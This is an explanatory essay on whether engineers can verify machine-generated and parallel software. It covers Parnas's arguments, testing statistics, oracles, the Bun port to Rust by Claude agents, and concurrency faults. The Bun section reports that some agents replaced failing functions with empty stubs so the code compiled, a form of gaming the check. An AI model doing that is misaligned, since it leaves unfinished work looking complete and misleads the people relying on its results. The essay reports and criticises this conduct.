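# Whether human engineers can verify and debug large, parallel, machine-generated software

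## What engineers rely on when they trust a program

Software verification is the branch of engineering that checks whether a program does what it is supposed to do. Its usual methods were developed for programs that people wrote by hand and other people could read. Much current software is hard to check with those methods because it can run to millions of lines, can do many things at once, and is increasingly written by a machine. The machine is usually an AI model, or more rarely an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate programs and keeps the ones that score best. Computer scientists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether engineers can check and fix such software.

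### The method, and a small example

Engineers traditionally work from the top down. They state what the program is for, divide it into modules, and define each module's interface, meaning the requests that other modules may make of it and what they get back. They build the modules, check each one alone, then join them and check the whole. When something goes wrong, they trace the trouble to one module and repair it there. This method is meant to spare anyone from having to understand the whole program at once, and it works only if the interfaces are narrow.

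A clinic might use a program that prints the day's patients in alphabetical order. Its *specification*, the statement of what it must do, should say that the names come out in alphabetical order and that each name appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. Without the second condition, a program that prints a blank page would satisfy the specification. *Verification* means checking the program against the specification, by running it on sample lists (testing), by having a colleague read the code (review) or by a mathematical argument that covers every possible list (proof). *Validation* means checking the specification against what the clinic wanted. If the receptionists look people up by surname but the specification doesn't mention surnames, the program can pass every verification check and still be useless to them.

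Suppose the code discards any entry that is identical to the one before it. That defect is a *fault*, and it may do no harm for months. But when two patients called Anna Berg have appointments on the same day, the printed list will show only one of them. This wrong behaviour, which a receptionist can see, is a *failure*.

Engineers still need a way to tell whether the list is wrong, which they call an *oracle*. The clinic can write one in a few lines of code that compare each name with the next and check that each name appears as many times as in the input. This oracle works for any sorting program, however the program works internally. Many programs have no such simple oracle, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

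### Modules are for people

How engineers divide a program into modules matters as much as whether they do. Parnas (1972) made this point in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a program that builds an index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, so that "trust in programs" also yields "in programs trust" and "programs trust in". It then prints all the results in alphabetical order.

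Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. The first time, he used separate modules to read the lines, form the shifted versions, sort them and print them, plus one to control the others, as he thought most programmers would. These modules shared tables in memory, so the programmer writing each one had to know how the tables were laid out. The second time, he listed the design decisions that were likely to change and gave each one to a single module that hid it from the rest. For example, only one module depended on how the lines were stored in memory, and the others called a function to get the character they needed.

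Then he went through some changes that an owner might plausibly want. Packing the characters into memory differently meant altering every module in the step-by-step version, but only one in the other. Storing the shifted lines differently meant altering three modules in the step-by-step version and one in the other. Parnas called his criterion *information hiding*. It bears on trust because it affects how easily someone can read the program. To understand the printing module in the step-by-step version, a reader has to know something about the sorting, shifting and input modules too. He thought a reader could understand the other version one module at a time.

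Parnas argued from an example, without experimental evidence. He called his claim about readability a "subjective judgment", and the index program was a toy that a good programmer could write in a week or two. He thought dividing a program by its processing steps worked well enough up to roughly 5,000 to 10,000 instructions.

He notes that the two versions could conceivably be identical once assembled, so that the computer would execute the same instructions. They would then differ in the descriptions that people use to change, document and understand the program. A program that only has to run does not need good modules, so a search that scores programs purely on their behaviour does not specifically select for them.

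### Where the method comes under strain

To trust a large program, engineers have to assume that somebody can keep track of how its modules affect one another. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why this is harder in software than in other fields of engineering. Older branches of engineering mostly deal with continuous behaviour, where a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so an engineer who keeps the parts within their normal range can rule out surprises mathematically. Digital hardware isn't continuous, but it consists largely of many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test in every state. Software has neither the continuity nor the repetition. Engineers can analyse each module completely and still be surprised by how the modules behave together, because more conditions can arise than anyone can keep in mind.

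Parallel execution undermines a more basic assumption, that a reader can follow a program's steps in order from start to finish. Parnas found that working programmers nearly always wrote code by imagining what the computer would do, step by step. He wrote that when several computers work at once, "there is no sequential program that one can study."

This can happen at the clinic if it has two front desks. Each desk's software reads the list, adds a patient and saves the result. If both do so at the same moment, the later save can erase the patient the other desk added. Each desk's code looks sensible by itself. The failure depends on the order of the steps, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly as each desk's software performs more steps.

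Engineers also rely on the people who wrote the program. Someone once knew why each part was there, and the next engineer can often ask them. Much of that knowledge, which the computer scientist Peter Naur called the programmers' theory of the program, never reaches the documentation. Evolved code, such as the sorting programs that Danny Hillis bred around 1990, has no such person to ask. An AI model will explain its code on request, but someone then has to check the explanation against the code.

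Machine authorship also changes how time is divided in a software project. Alenezi (2026) points out in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* that the standard ways of organising a project assume that writing the code is the slow part. He concludes from a review of 23 studies that checking has become the slow part. His selection criteria were loose, so the review is weak evidence about how far this has gone. The shift is still plausible, because generating code faster does not help engineers read it faster.

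### Parnas against missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to intercept nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas resigned from its computing panel in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays on why nobody could make the software trustworthy. He did not object to defence work; he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In his *Statement on SDI* (1985), the AI researcher John McCarthy quoted the journal *Science* as saying that the resignation had exposed a controversy among computer scientists over whether the plan was feasible.

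Parnas began with an unflattering account of how ordinary software becomes good enough to use. Programmers don't expect to be right the first time, so they test, correct and test again. Managers release the program when new errors turn up slowly enough to be tolerable. Users then find more errors. Programmers flew out by helicopter to fix software on Navy ships, and Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He wrote that "it is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable".

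Missile defence would rule out nearly all of this. No one could test the system under realistic conditions before a war, and the war would end too soon for anyone to repair the system. The designers would not know how the enemy's warheads and decoys behaved, so they could not write a specification they had reason to believe. The attack might destroy some of the computers and the links between them, and nobody could predict which. The program would also be the largest anyone had attempted, made of components that different groups would keep changing separately. He concluded that even if the builders succeeded, they would have no way to know it.

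He did not think better engineering would close the gap. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild a real-time program using the methods he recommended, including information hiding. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still going in 1985. He reported that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them or the need for testing. Even a module to hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape was unexpectedly hard to design, because nobody had designed one before. This suggests that designing good modules takes experience with similar systems, which nobody had for missile defence.

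Parnas also argued that automatic programming, in which someone writes the specification and the computer finds the program, would not help. In the 1940s, he noted, the phrase referred to a system that punched the right holes in a paper tape. Later it meant compilers for languages like Fortran. He said it had always been "a euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer had before. If the specification spells out the procedure, writing it is programming. If it only describes the desired result, he expected the computer to produce a hopelessly inefficient program, and he had seen people make mistakes in such specifications just as they do in code.

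The argument about efficiency has not held up well as a general rule, since AI models now write usable software from requests in plain English. The argument about mistakes in the specification still holds, because a machine that faithfully turns a request into code will reproduce any mistakes in the request. For missile defence, nobody had the information to get the request right. Parnas raised the same objection to mathematical proof, which in his experience had only succeeded on programs of well under 500 lines. He said that if someone had handed him a proof of the missile software, he would not have known what it meant.

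### Kelly, Bailey and the case for evolving programs

Nine years later, the magazine editor Kevin Kelly reached a much more optimistic conclusion from similar difficulties. In *Out of Control*, Kelly (1994) described parallel software as a tangle of simultaneous causes that nobody can check for flaws, since there is "no narrative to step through". He quoted Tom Ray, who bred self-copying programs inside a computer and thought that programming a massively parallel machine was "probably beyond us". Because evolution already works in parallel, Kelly argued, people should stick to small, elegant systems and let artificial evolution write the big, messy ones.

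Kelly took the psychology behind this from James Bailey, the marketing director of Thinking Machines, a company that sold parallel computers. Bailey (1992), in *A New Era in Computation*, pointed out that until the 1940s a "computer" was a person who did sums for a living. The American army's ballistics laboratory employed nearly two hundred of them to calculate artillery tables during the Second World War. People calculate one step at a time and hold few intermediate results in their heads, and the first electronic machines copied that way of working. Scientists had also mostly chosen problems that suited it. Bailey suggested that whole kinds of calculation might therefore have gone unexplored, because they only make sense when everything changes at once.

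Kelly went much further than Bailey, who wrote that evolutionary techniques "might some day" let parallel computers program themselves, and that a sequential computer can carry out any computation a parallel one can. Bailey also wrote that nobody worried about the answers from the first electronic computers, because a person could act as the oracle, doing the same sum with the same method and comparing the results. The newer methods had no such check, and he admitted that "looks like a fluid, swirls like a fluid" was an unsatisfying way to validate a simulation of a fluid.

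The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worked on evolutionary methods herself, was unconvinced by Kelly's version. In her review of his book, Mitchell (1995) found his talk of a special "nonlinear" causality semi-mystical. She thought it amounted to little more than the fact that networks of many connected parts are generally hard to analyse mathematically. She called evolutionary methods "promising but not proven". In the same collection as Bailey's essay, Deng, Glimm and Sharp described a more ordinary way to program parallel machines, which is to break the problem into subtasks that seldom need to communicate and give each processor one of them. This is top-down division again, and they said the difficulty lay in applying the general strategy to particular cases.

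Evolving a program still requires a specification, because someone has to choose the score that decides which programs survive. If they reward only alphabetical order, they may end up with a program that outputs nothing, since an empty list is already in order.

### How much code machines now write

AI companies report that AI already writes a large share of their code. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave that figure on 22 April 2026 and that engineers must approve the code. These figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts merged code and Google counts new code. A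 survey by the software company Sonar used a third measure, asking 1,149 professionals how much of their code AI had "generated or significantly assisted" in 2025, and their estimates averaged 42%. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Boris Cherny gave 100% for his own code, while a spokesperson gave 70% to 90% for the whole company. It also cited a study in *Science* that estimated the AI-written share of American Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub at about 29%. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026) notes. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking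 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, Pichai no longer considers the percentage a meaningful measure and now looks at how many changes engineers submit and how many they have to reverse.

### Reading, checking and repairing

Arguments about large, parallel, machine-generated software often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether people can read all of it, whether they can establish that it has a stated property, and whether they can repair it when it fails.

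Kelly may have been right that nobody can step through a large parallel program, but he was wrong to infer that nobody can check anything about it. The clinic's few lines of checking code will catch a missing patient whether the sorting program is tidy, messy or evolved. They only show that today's list is right, so tomorrow's needs checking again. Reading the whole program doesn't guarantee that it's correct either, because a careful engineer could go through every line of the software for the two front desks and never consider what happens when both save at once.

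If the clinic's new program fails, the staff can go back to last week's version and keep seeing patients before anyone has found the fault. Someone still has to find and fix it later, and Parnas warned that programmers who have to remember too much about a program tend to create new problems when they correct old ones. A missile defence system would have had no earlier version worth going back to, and no time to install one. Parnas's argument is therefore much weaker against software that people can test in realistic use and withdraw when it fails, however much of it a machine wrote, but it still mostly holds for software that must work the first time it is really used.

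## What testing can and cannot establish

An engineer tests a program by running it on a chosen input and checking the output with an oracle. A pass establishes what the program did with that input but little else, because untried inputs vastly outnumber tried ones. A list of thirty patients, for example, can reach the clinic's sorting program in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders. Software also lacks the continuity that Parnas saw in older branches of engineering, so a program that sorts thirty names correctly can still fail on twenty-nine.

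Testing a large program is a kind of sampling, like an opinion poll. If the test inputs resemble the ones users will supply, in roughly the same proportions, a long run of passed tests puts an upper limit on how often the program will fail in use, though that limit never reaches zero.

### What a clean run is worth

If a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, engineers usually take the highest plausible λ to be the rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T. For a program that handles separate requests, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 3/n failures per request after n requests without a failure.

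A thousand hours of testing without a failure rules out only failure rates above one every 333 hours. A program that fails every 500 hours on average still has about a one-in-seven chance of running for a thousand hours without failing. Ruling out lower failure rates requires proportionally longer runs.

| Claim: no more than one failure in | Clean hours needed | One copy running | 1,000 copies running |
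|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years | about 340 years |

The last row comes from aviation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say that probably the most quoted requirement is for civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They thought it unreasonable that the official requirement excluded software faults. They did not consider the number extravagant, because a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

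In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made a related calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that if a system exactly met this target, testers running one copy should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies should expect to wait 114 years. They added that such systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

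Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run cleanly for t₀ hours, should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). Even odds of a billion clean hours therefore require a billion clean hours of testing. An engineer with good reasons to trust the program can start from a stronger belief, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that belief. In their example, someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours, and can only test for a thousand, has to more or less believe the program will achieve this before testing starts.

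Programs usually improve as people find and fix faults, so engineers might try to extrapolate from that improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a published experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to under 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the flight target, and finding the last fault alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

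Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

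### When the arithmetic applies

The 3/T limit applies to a program in a particular setting. If the clinic's testers only ever use lists of different names, they can run the program for a year and learn nothing about how it handles two patients called Anna Berg. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs be statistically representative of real ones, and point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

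The program also has to stay the same while the hours of testing accumulate. A repair can introduce a new fault, so testers would have to run the repaired version for a long time before trusting it as much as the old one. This is difficult for teams that use coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run programs and tests over many steps, because if agents merge changes all day, no single version accumulates many hours. An engineer may reasonably argue that a small change left most of the program alone, but has to support that argument by examining the code, since the hours without failure don't support it by themselves.

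Statistical testing can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The testing time needed depends partly on how often a system receives input. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, it would take about 16 days of testing to show that the system met their flight target. They regarded this as little help with aircraft, whose flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second.

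Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that, after two decades, people still credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that cheap computers had moved it by letting engineers simulate far more testing. The doubt is then whether the simulation and the oracle are correct.

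### Finding an oracle

Many programs lack a simple oracle like the clinic's, a difficulty computer scientists call the oracle problem. For example, nobody can check a weather forecast on the day the program makes it. A person can judge ten outputs, perhaps a hundred, which is far too few for an argument that needs millions. Butler and Finelli noted that checking the answers often makes a test take much longer than running the program.

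Engineers can sometimes test a program by comparing it with another that does the same job. If the clinic replaces its sorting program, it can run the old and new programs on last year's lists and investigate every case where the results differ. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance, but it misses any mistake that both programs make.

Shared mistakes are common even when different people write the programs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programmers make similar errors and that some inputs are difficult, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely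 than usual to make another fail.

In *property-based testing*, an engineer states a condition that every output must meet, and a tool generates random inputs and checks the condition on each. The clinic could use the two conditions in its specification. Whether the tests expose the Anna Berg fault depends on how the tool generates names. If it generates random eight-letter names, a list of thirty will contain a duplicate about once in 480 million lists, and the fault will go undetected. If it draws from a pool of a hundred names, nearly every list will contain a duplicate, and the fault will show up at once.

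*Fuzzing* needs even less from an oracle. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs, such as a patient's name 70,000 characters long or a file that stops halfway through a word, and watches for crashes, hangs and illegal uses of memory. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those further. The tester doesn't have to know the right output, because a crash is wrong in any case, but a program that prints the wrong patients without any of these failures will pass.

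### Porting Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these faults before the program can run. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the work, though Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

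He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Other instances of Claude worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. One Claude translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 Claudes working at once produced 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

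The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up. Some agents removed errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stubs, which compile. Programs produced by evolutionary search exploit weak checks in much the same way. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the stubs stopped appearing within hours.

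The main oracle was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test Bun regardless of the language Bun was written in. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig. He did not review the million new lines in the usual sense. When an agent kept making a mistake, he changed its instructions instead of editing the code himself. He merged the result on 14 May.

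Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the new Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed this by searching the copy on his computer, where he found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. When Sumner published his account in July, everyone else could use the new Bun only as a preview.

By then he knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust runs it only in the developers' version, so the fault appeared only in the version released to users. Bun also crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the last byte. An agent had also left in a placeholder number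 that cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

Most of these got through because the tests cover only a sample of the ways people use Bun. The test suite evidently contained no project large enough to reach the lower limit, but some users had one. The suite had also missed faults in the old version. Sumner counts 128 in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, from memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. Passing the same suite is good evidence that the new Bun behaves like the old one in the situations the tests cover.

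After the merge, the team ran fuzzers continuously on every part of Bun that reads structured text. By July they had run those parts 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Putting 100 billion into the 3/n formula would be a mistake, because the fuzzers' inputs don't resemble what users type and the fuzzers wouldn't detect a wrong answer that causes no crash.

### A generated operating system

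Bun's agents had a working program to copy line by line, whereas the agents in *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) wrote code from a specification. One agent turned xv6, a small operating system for teaching, into about 8,000 lines of structured description, which a developer helped to clarify and then inspected. Another agent used the description to write about 13,000 lines of C in 259 modules. The resulting system, SpecOS, starts up on a simulated computer and passes all 70 of xv6's functional tests.

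Zhang and colleagues call this functional evidence, not a proof. Seventy tests are few for an operating system, and they reach much of the code only indirectly, through the functions the system offers to users. They also cover few of the orders in which parallel activities can occur, which is a problem for any test suite.

More detailed evidence came from an AI model, GPT-5.4, which compared each generated module with the original. It judged all 259 equivalent when either of two larger models had written them, and 90.3% when a smaller model had. One of the larger models was GPT-5.4 itself, so in that case it was judging its own code. The perfect scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong modules GPT-5.4 would have caught.

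One failure in their separate trial on eleven Linux faults involved making the system reject damaged data on NTFS disks. The agents' patch stopped the system from reading past the end of a record, but still let it read from the wrong place inside the record. A fuzzer that looks for crashes might well have missed the remaining error.

### Test suites with their own faults

Test suites are software too, and researchers have closely studied one, SWE-bench Verified, because AI companies used it to compare models. It consists of 500 problems from real Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the fault and writes a patch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that the benchmark then runs tests that failed because of the fault and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. "Verified" means that people had checked the problems, according to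 OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen problems and solutions in their training. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected working patches in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the problems that models usually passed. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but any benchmark that grades patches by running tests can also reject patches that work.

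A bad patch that passes the tests is the more worrying error for anyone who wants to use the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for such patches by asking maintainers of three of the projects to review patches as if they were *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared code base). *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the rejected ones did not fix the underlying problem.

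The study had only four reviewers, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may be out of date. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments, and it does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do. The study does show that a patch can pass a real project's tests even when the project's own maintainers consider it broken.

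### When the model also writes the tests

Suppose the clinic asks a model for both the program and its tests, and again forgets to say that names should be sorted by surname. The model assumes it should sort by first name, so its program puts Anna Berg before Zoe Adams, and its tests expect the same order. The tests all pass, even though the clinic wanted the opposite order. They do confirm that the program matches the model's interpretation of the request, which is useful because models also make mistakes when implementing their own interpretations.

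Tests catch more errors when their mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the code. If a model misread one request in a hundred, and independent tests missed one misreading in a hundred, about one request in ten thousand would produce a wrong program that passes its tests. If the tests were based on the same misreading as the code, the rate would stay close to one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson found that even programs written by people working separately tend to fail on the same inputs, and two instances of one model presumably have more in common than two people do.

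Separating the roles still helps. In the Bun port, a reviewing Claude that had seen none of the translator's reasoning noticed that some code released memory another component was still using, even though the code compiled and looked plausible. Releasing memory that is still in use is a mistake in any program, but a reviewer can't tell whether the clinic wanted surnames without seeing the original request.

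Tests that a model writes after the code also help keep a program's behaviour unchanged. They record what the program does today, so they will fail if an agent later changes that behaviour by accident. They will also fail when someone corrects a fault that they recorded as normal.

The Bun port avoided most of this because its tests existed before the Rust code, so the agents could not base the expected answers on their own work. A team building something new has no existing tests. It can ask a model for thousands of them, but someone who knows what the program is for must still supply a few correct answers, or at least a few conditions that every answer must meet. For the clinic, that means two short conditions and the word "surname", which a receptionist could check without reading the code.

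## Why parallel programs are hard to check

A sorting program that does one thing at a time gives the same output whenever it runs on the same list. A program that does several things at once can pass a test and later fail the same test, because its activities took their steps in a different order. Testers therefore have to sample the possible orders as well as the inputs, but they usually control only the inputs.

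Most parallel programs consist of *threads*, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. An *interleaving* is one possible order of the threads' steps.

### Races, atomicity violations and deadlocks

Suppose the clinic's two front desks share a counter of the day's appointments. To add an appointment, a desk's software reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. If the counter stands at 12 and both desks add an appointment at once, this can happen:

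| Step | Desk 1 | Desk 2 | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 12 | | 12 |
| 2 | | reads 12 | 12 |
| 3 | adds one, gets 13 | | 12 |
| 4 | | adds one, gets 13 | 12 |
| 5 | writes 13 | | 13 |
| 6 | | writes 13 | 13 |

Two patients now have appointments, but the counter has gone up by only one. This is a *data race*, which occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time without synchronising and at least one of them writes to it. These six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and only the two in which one desk finishes before the other starts give the right answer.

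The usual fix is a *lock*, which only one thread can hold at a time. If each desk takes the lock before it reads the counter and releases it after writing, the other desk has to wait and the count is correct.

Programmers can still put locks in the wrong places. Suppose each of two desks takes the lock to check that the ten o'clock slot is free, releases it, and then takes it again to book the slot. Every access happens under the lock, so there is no data race. But both desks can check before either books, and two patients end up with the same slot. This is an *atomicity violation*, meaning that another thread ran between steps that should have happened as a unit. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from the database MySQL. One thread checked that a piece of text existed and then printed it, but a second thread could remove the text in between, which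 crashed the program.

Locks can also cause a *deadlock*. If desk 1 has locked a patient's record and needs the calendar, while desk 2 has locked the calendar and needs the same record, each will wait for the other forever.

### Counting the orders

The steps of n threads, with k steps each, can be interleaved in (nk)!/(k!)ⁿ ways. The numerator counts every ordering of all the steps, and dividing by the denominator removes the orderings that put a thread's own steps out of order. Two threads of ten steps have 184,756 interleavings. Three such threads have about 5.6 trillion, which would take about 64 days to try at a million per second. Real threads can perform millions of steps.

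Some interleavings are also much more likely than others. A desk needs only a few billionths of a second to update the counter, so it nearly always finishes undisturbed, and months of testing might never produce one of the 18 bad orders. A busier day or a computer with more processors changes the odds, so the 3/n limit on the failure rate holds only for machines and workloads with timing similar to that in the test.

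### Failures that come and go

An engineer who investigates a failure usually adds code to record what the program is doing, or pauses it in a debugger. Both change the program's timing, which can make the failure disappear. Lu and colleagues quote a developer who worked on the Mozilla browser all day and saw one failure only once a day. Another developer had seen a failure only once, on a machine with two processors. The programmers gave up trying to reproduce the second failure and submitted a patch based on a guess that turned out to be wrong.

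Some failures don't correspond to any interleaving. Suppose each desk has a flag in shared memory. Before editing the patient list, a desk raises its own flag and then checks that the other's is down. Under any interleaving, the desk that raises its flag second will see the first desk's flag, so they can't both go ahead. On real processors they can, because each processor may briefly hold its latest writes in a private buffer, and both desks can check before either flag becomes visible to the other. Compilers can cause similar failures by rearranging instructions to make a program faster.

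Engineers call this *weak memory ordering*. Java guarantees that a program with no data races will behave as if its steps were interleaved, so programmers who synchronise everything properly can mostly ignore the problem. The rules for other programs are much harder to understand. Lee (2006) mentions in *The problem with threads* that there was considerable debate about what even "astonishingly trivial programs" might do under Java's rules.

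### Lee's case against threads

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that threads were the wrong way to write parallel programs. His argument starts with why ordinary sequential programs are manageable. A sequential program determines each state of the machine from the previous state alone, so a run that finishes computes a function from the starting state to the final one. Engineers can therefore replace one program with another that computes the same function.

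With two threads, either one may take the next step, so the current state no longer determines the next one. Programs that are equivalent when run alone may then stop being equivalent. For example, one program might add two to a counter in a single step, while another adds one twice. Run alone, they give the same result. But if the counter starts at an even number, a second thread can read an odd number between the second program's two additions, which can't happen with the first program. This weakens the top-down method, which depends on engineers being able to swap one module for another that does the same job.

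Lee illustrated the difficulty with a few lines of Java for a common task. An object holds a value, keeps a list of listeners (other parts of the program that need to know the value) and notifies them when the value changes. The code works with one thread, but if there are two, one can add a listener while the other is going through the list, which will probably crash the program.

Putting a lock around both operations prevents the crash but can cause a deadlock. A listener may wait for a lock held by a second thread while that thread waits to add a listener. The next version avoids this by copying the list under the lock and notifying the listeners after releasing it. But if two threads set the value at nearly the same time, the notifications can arrive in the opposite order from the updates and leave the listeners with an out-of-date value. Lee says programmers can make the code robust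 in Java, but only by thinking intricately about how the threads' steps can interleave.

Lee's group had also run into the problem on a larger scale. In early 2000 they wrote the core of Ptolemy II, a program for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. Concurrency experts took part in the design and code reviews, and tests with 100% code coverage ran every night on a two-processor machine. The program became widely used, and every use ran this code, but four years later it deadlocked. Lee's slides say this happened during a demonstration on 26 April 2004. They also show a comment in the code warning that a lock on one function could cause a deadlock, so the programmers had considered this danger. Full code coverage could not rule it out, because it means only that the tests ran all the code, not that they ran it in every order.

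From this experience Lee concluded that testing might never reveal all the problems in a nontrivial multithreaded program. He also conjectured that most such programs were full of similar faults, which had stayed hidden because computers did so little in parallel. If programmers used threads more heavily on multicore processors, he wrote, the next generation of computers would "become nearly unusable". That didn't happen, although almost every phone and laptop now has several cores. Perhaps the faults were less common than he supposed, or people put up with the failures and restarted the program.

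Threads can interleave in any order, and programmers then use locks to exclude the bad orders. Lee proposed starting instead with components that interact in a fixed way, and allowing variable order only where the program needs it and the reader can see it. His version of the listener program is a diagram in which two sources of values feed a consumer and an observer through a block called Merge. The order can vary only at Merge. The consumer and the observer receive every value in the same order, and the program can't deadlock because the diagram contains no loops.

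Lee proposed that programmers keep using Java or C++ inside each component and connect the components in a separate *coordination language*. Threads would still run underneath, in code maintained by specialists. Lee conceded that coordination languages had existed for a long time without becoming widely used.

A simpler change is for threads to send each other messages instead of sharing memory, but Lee warned that message passing can be just as unpredictable. The designers of the programming language Go encourage message passing. In *Understanding Real-World Concurrency Bugs in Go*, Tu and colleagues (2019) analysed 171 concurrency faults in six popular Go programs and attributed more than half to problems specific to Go.

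### What real faults require

The number of possible interleavings is a poor guide to how many an engineer has to try. Lu and colleagues examined 105 concurrency faults that programmers had found and fixed in MySQL, the Apache web server, Mozilla and OpenOffice, which had one to four million lines of code each. MySQL and Apache could run hundreds of threads, but 101 of the 105 faults needed no more than two threads to cause a failure. A heavy load made many failures more likely but did not change the number of threads they required.

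For about 92% of the faults, enforcing a particular order among at most four memory accesses or lock operations would guarantee a failure. Of the 74 faults that were not deadlocks, 49 involved a single variable. All but two of the 74 were atomicity violations or *order violations*, in which the programmer assumed that one step would come before another but did nothing to ensure it. In Mozilla, for instance, a new thread could read a variable before its parent thread had set the variable.

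Checking groups of four memory accesses instead of whole interleavings makes the search much smaller. Two threads that make 500 accesses each have about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ interleavings, but their 1,000 accesses form only about 41 billion groups of four. That number is still large, though it grows far more slowly than the number of interleavings as the program gets longer.

The sample probably makes concurrency faults look simpler than they are. Lu and colleagues searched for bug reports that contained words like "race" and "deadlock", and kept the ones that explained the cause clearly. This excluded faults that nobody could reproduce or explain, which may well need more threads or accesses.

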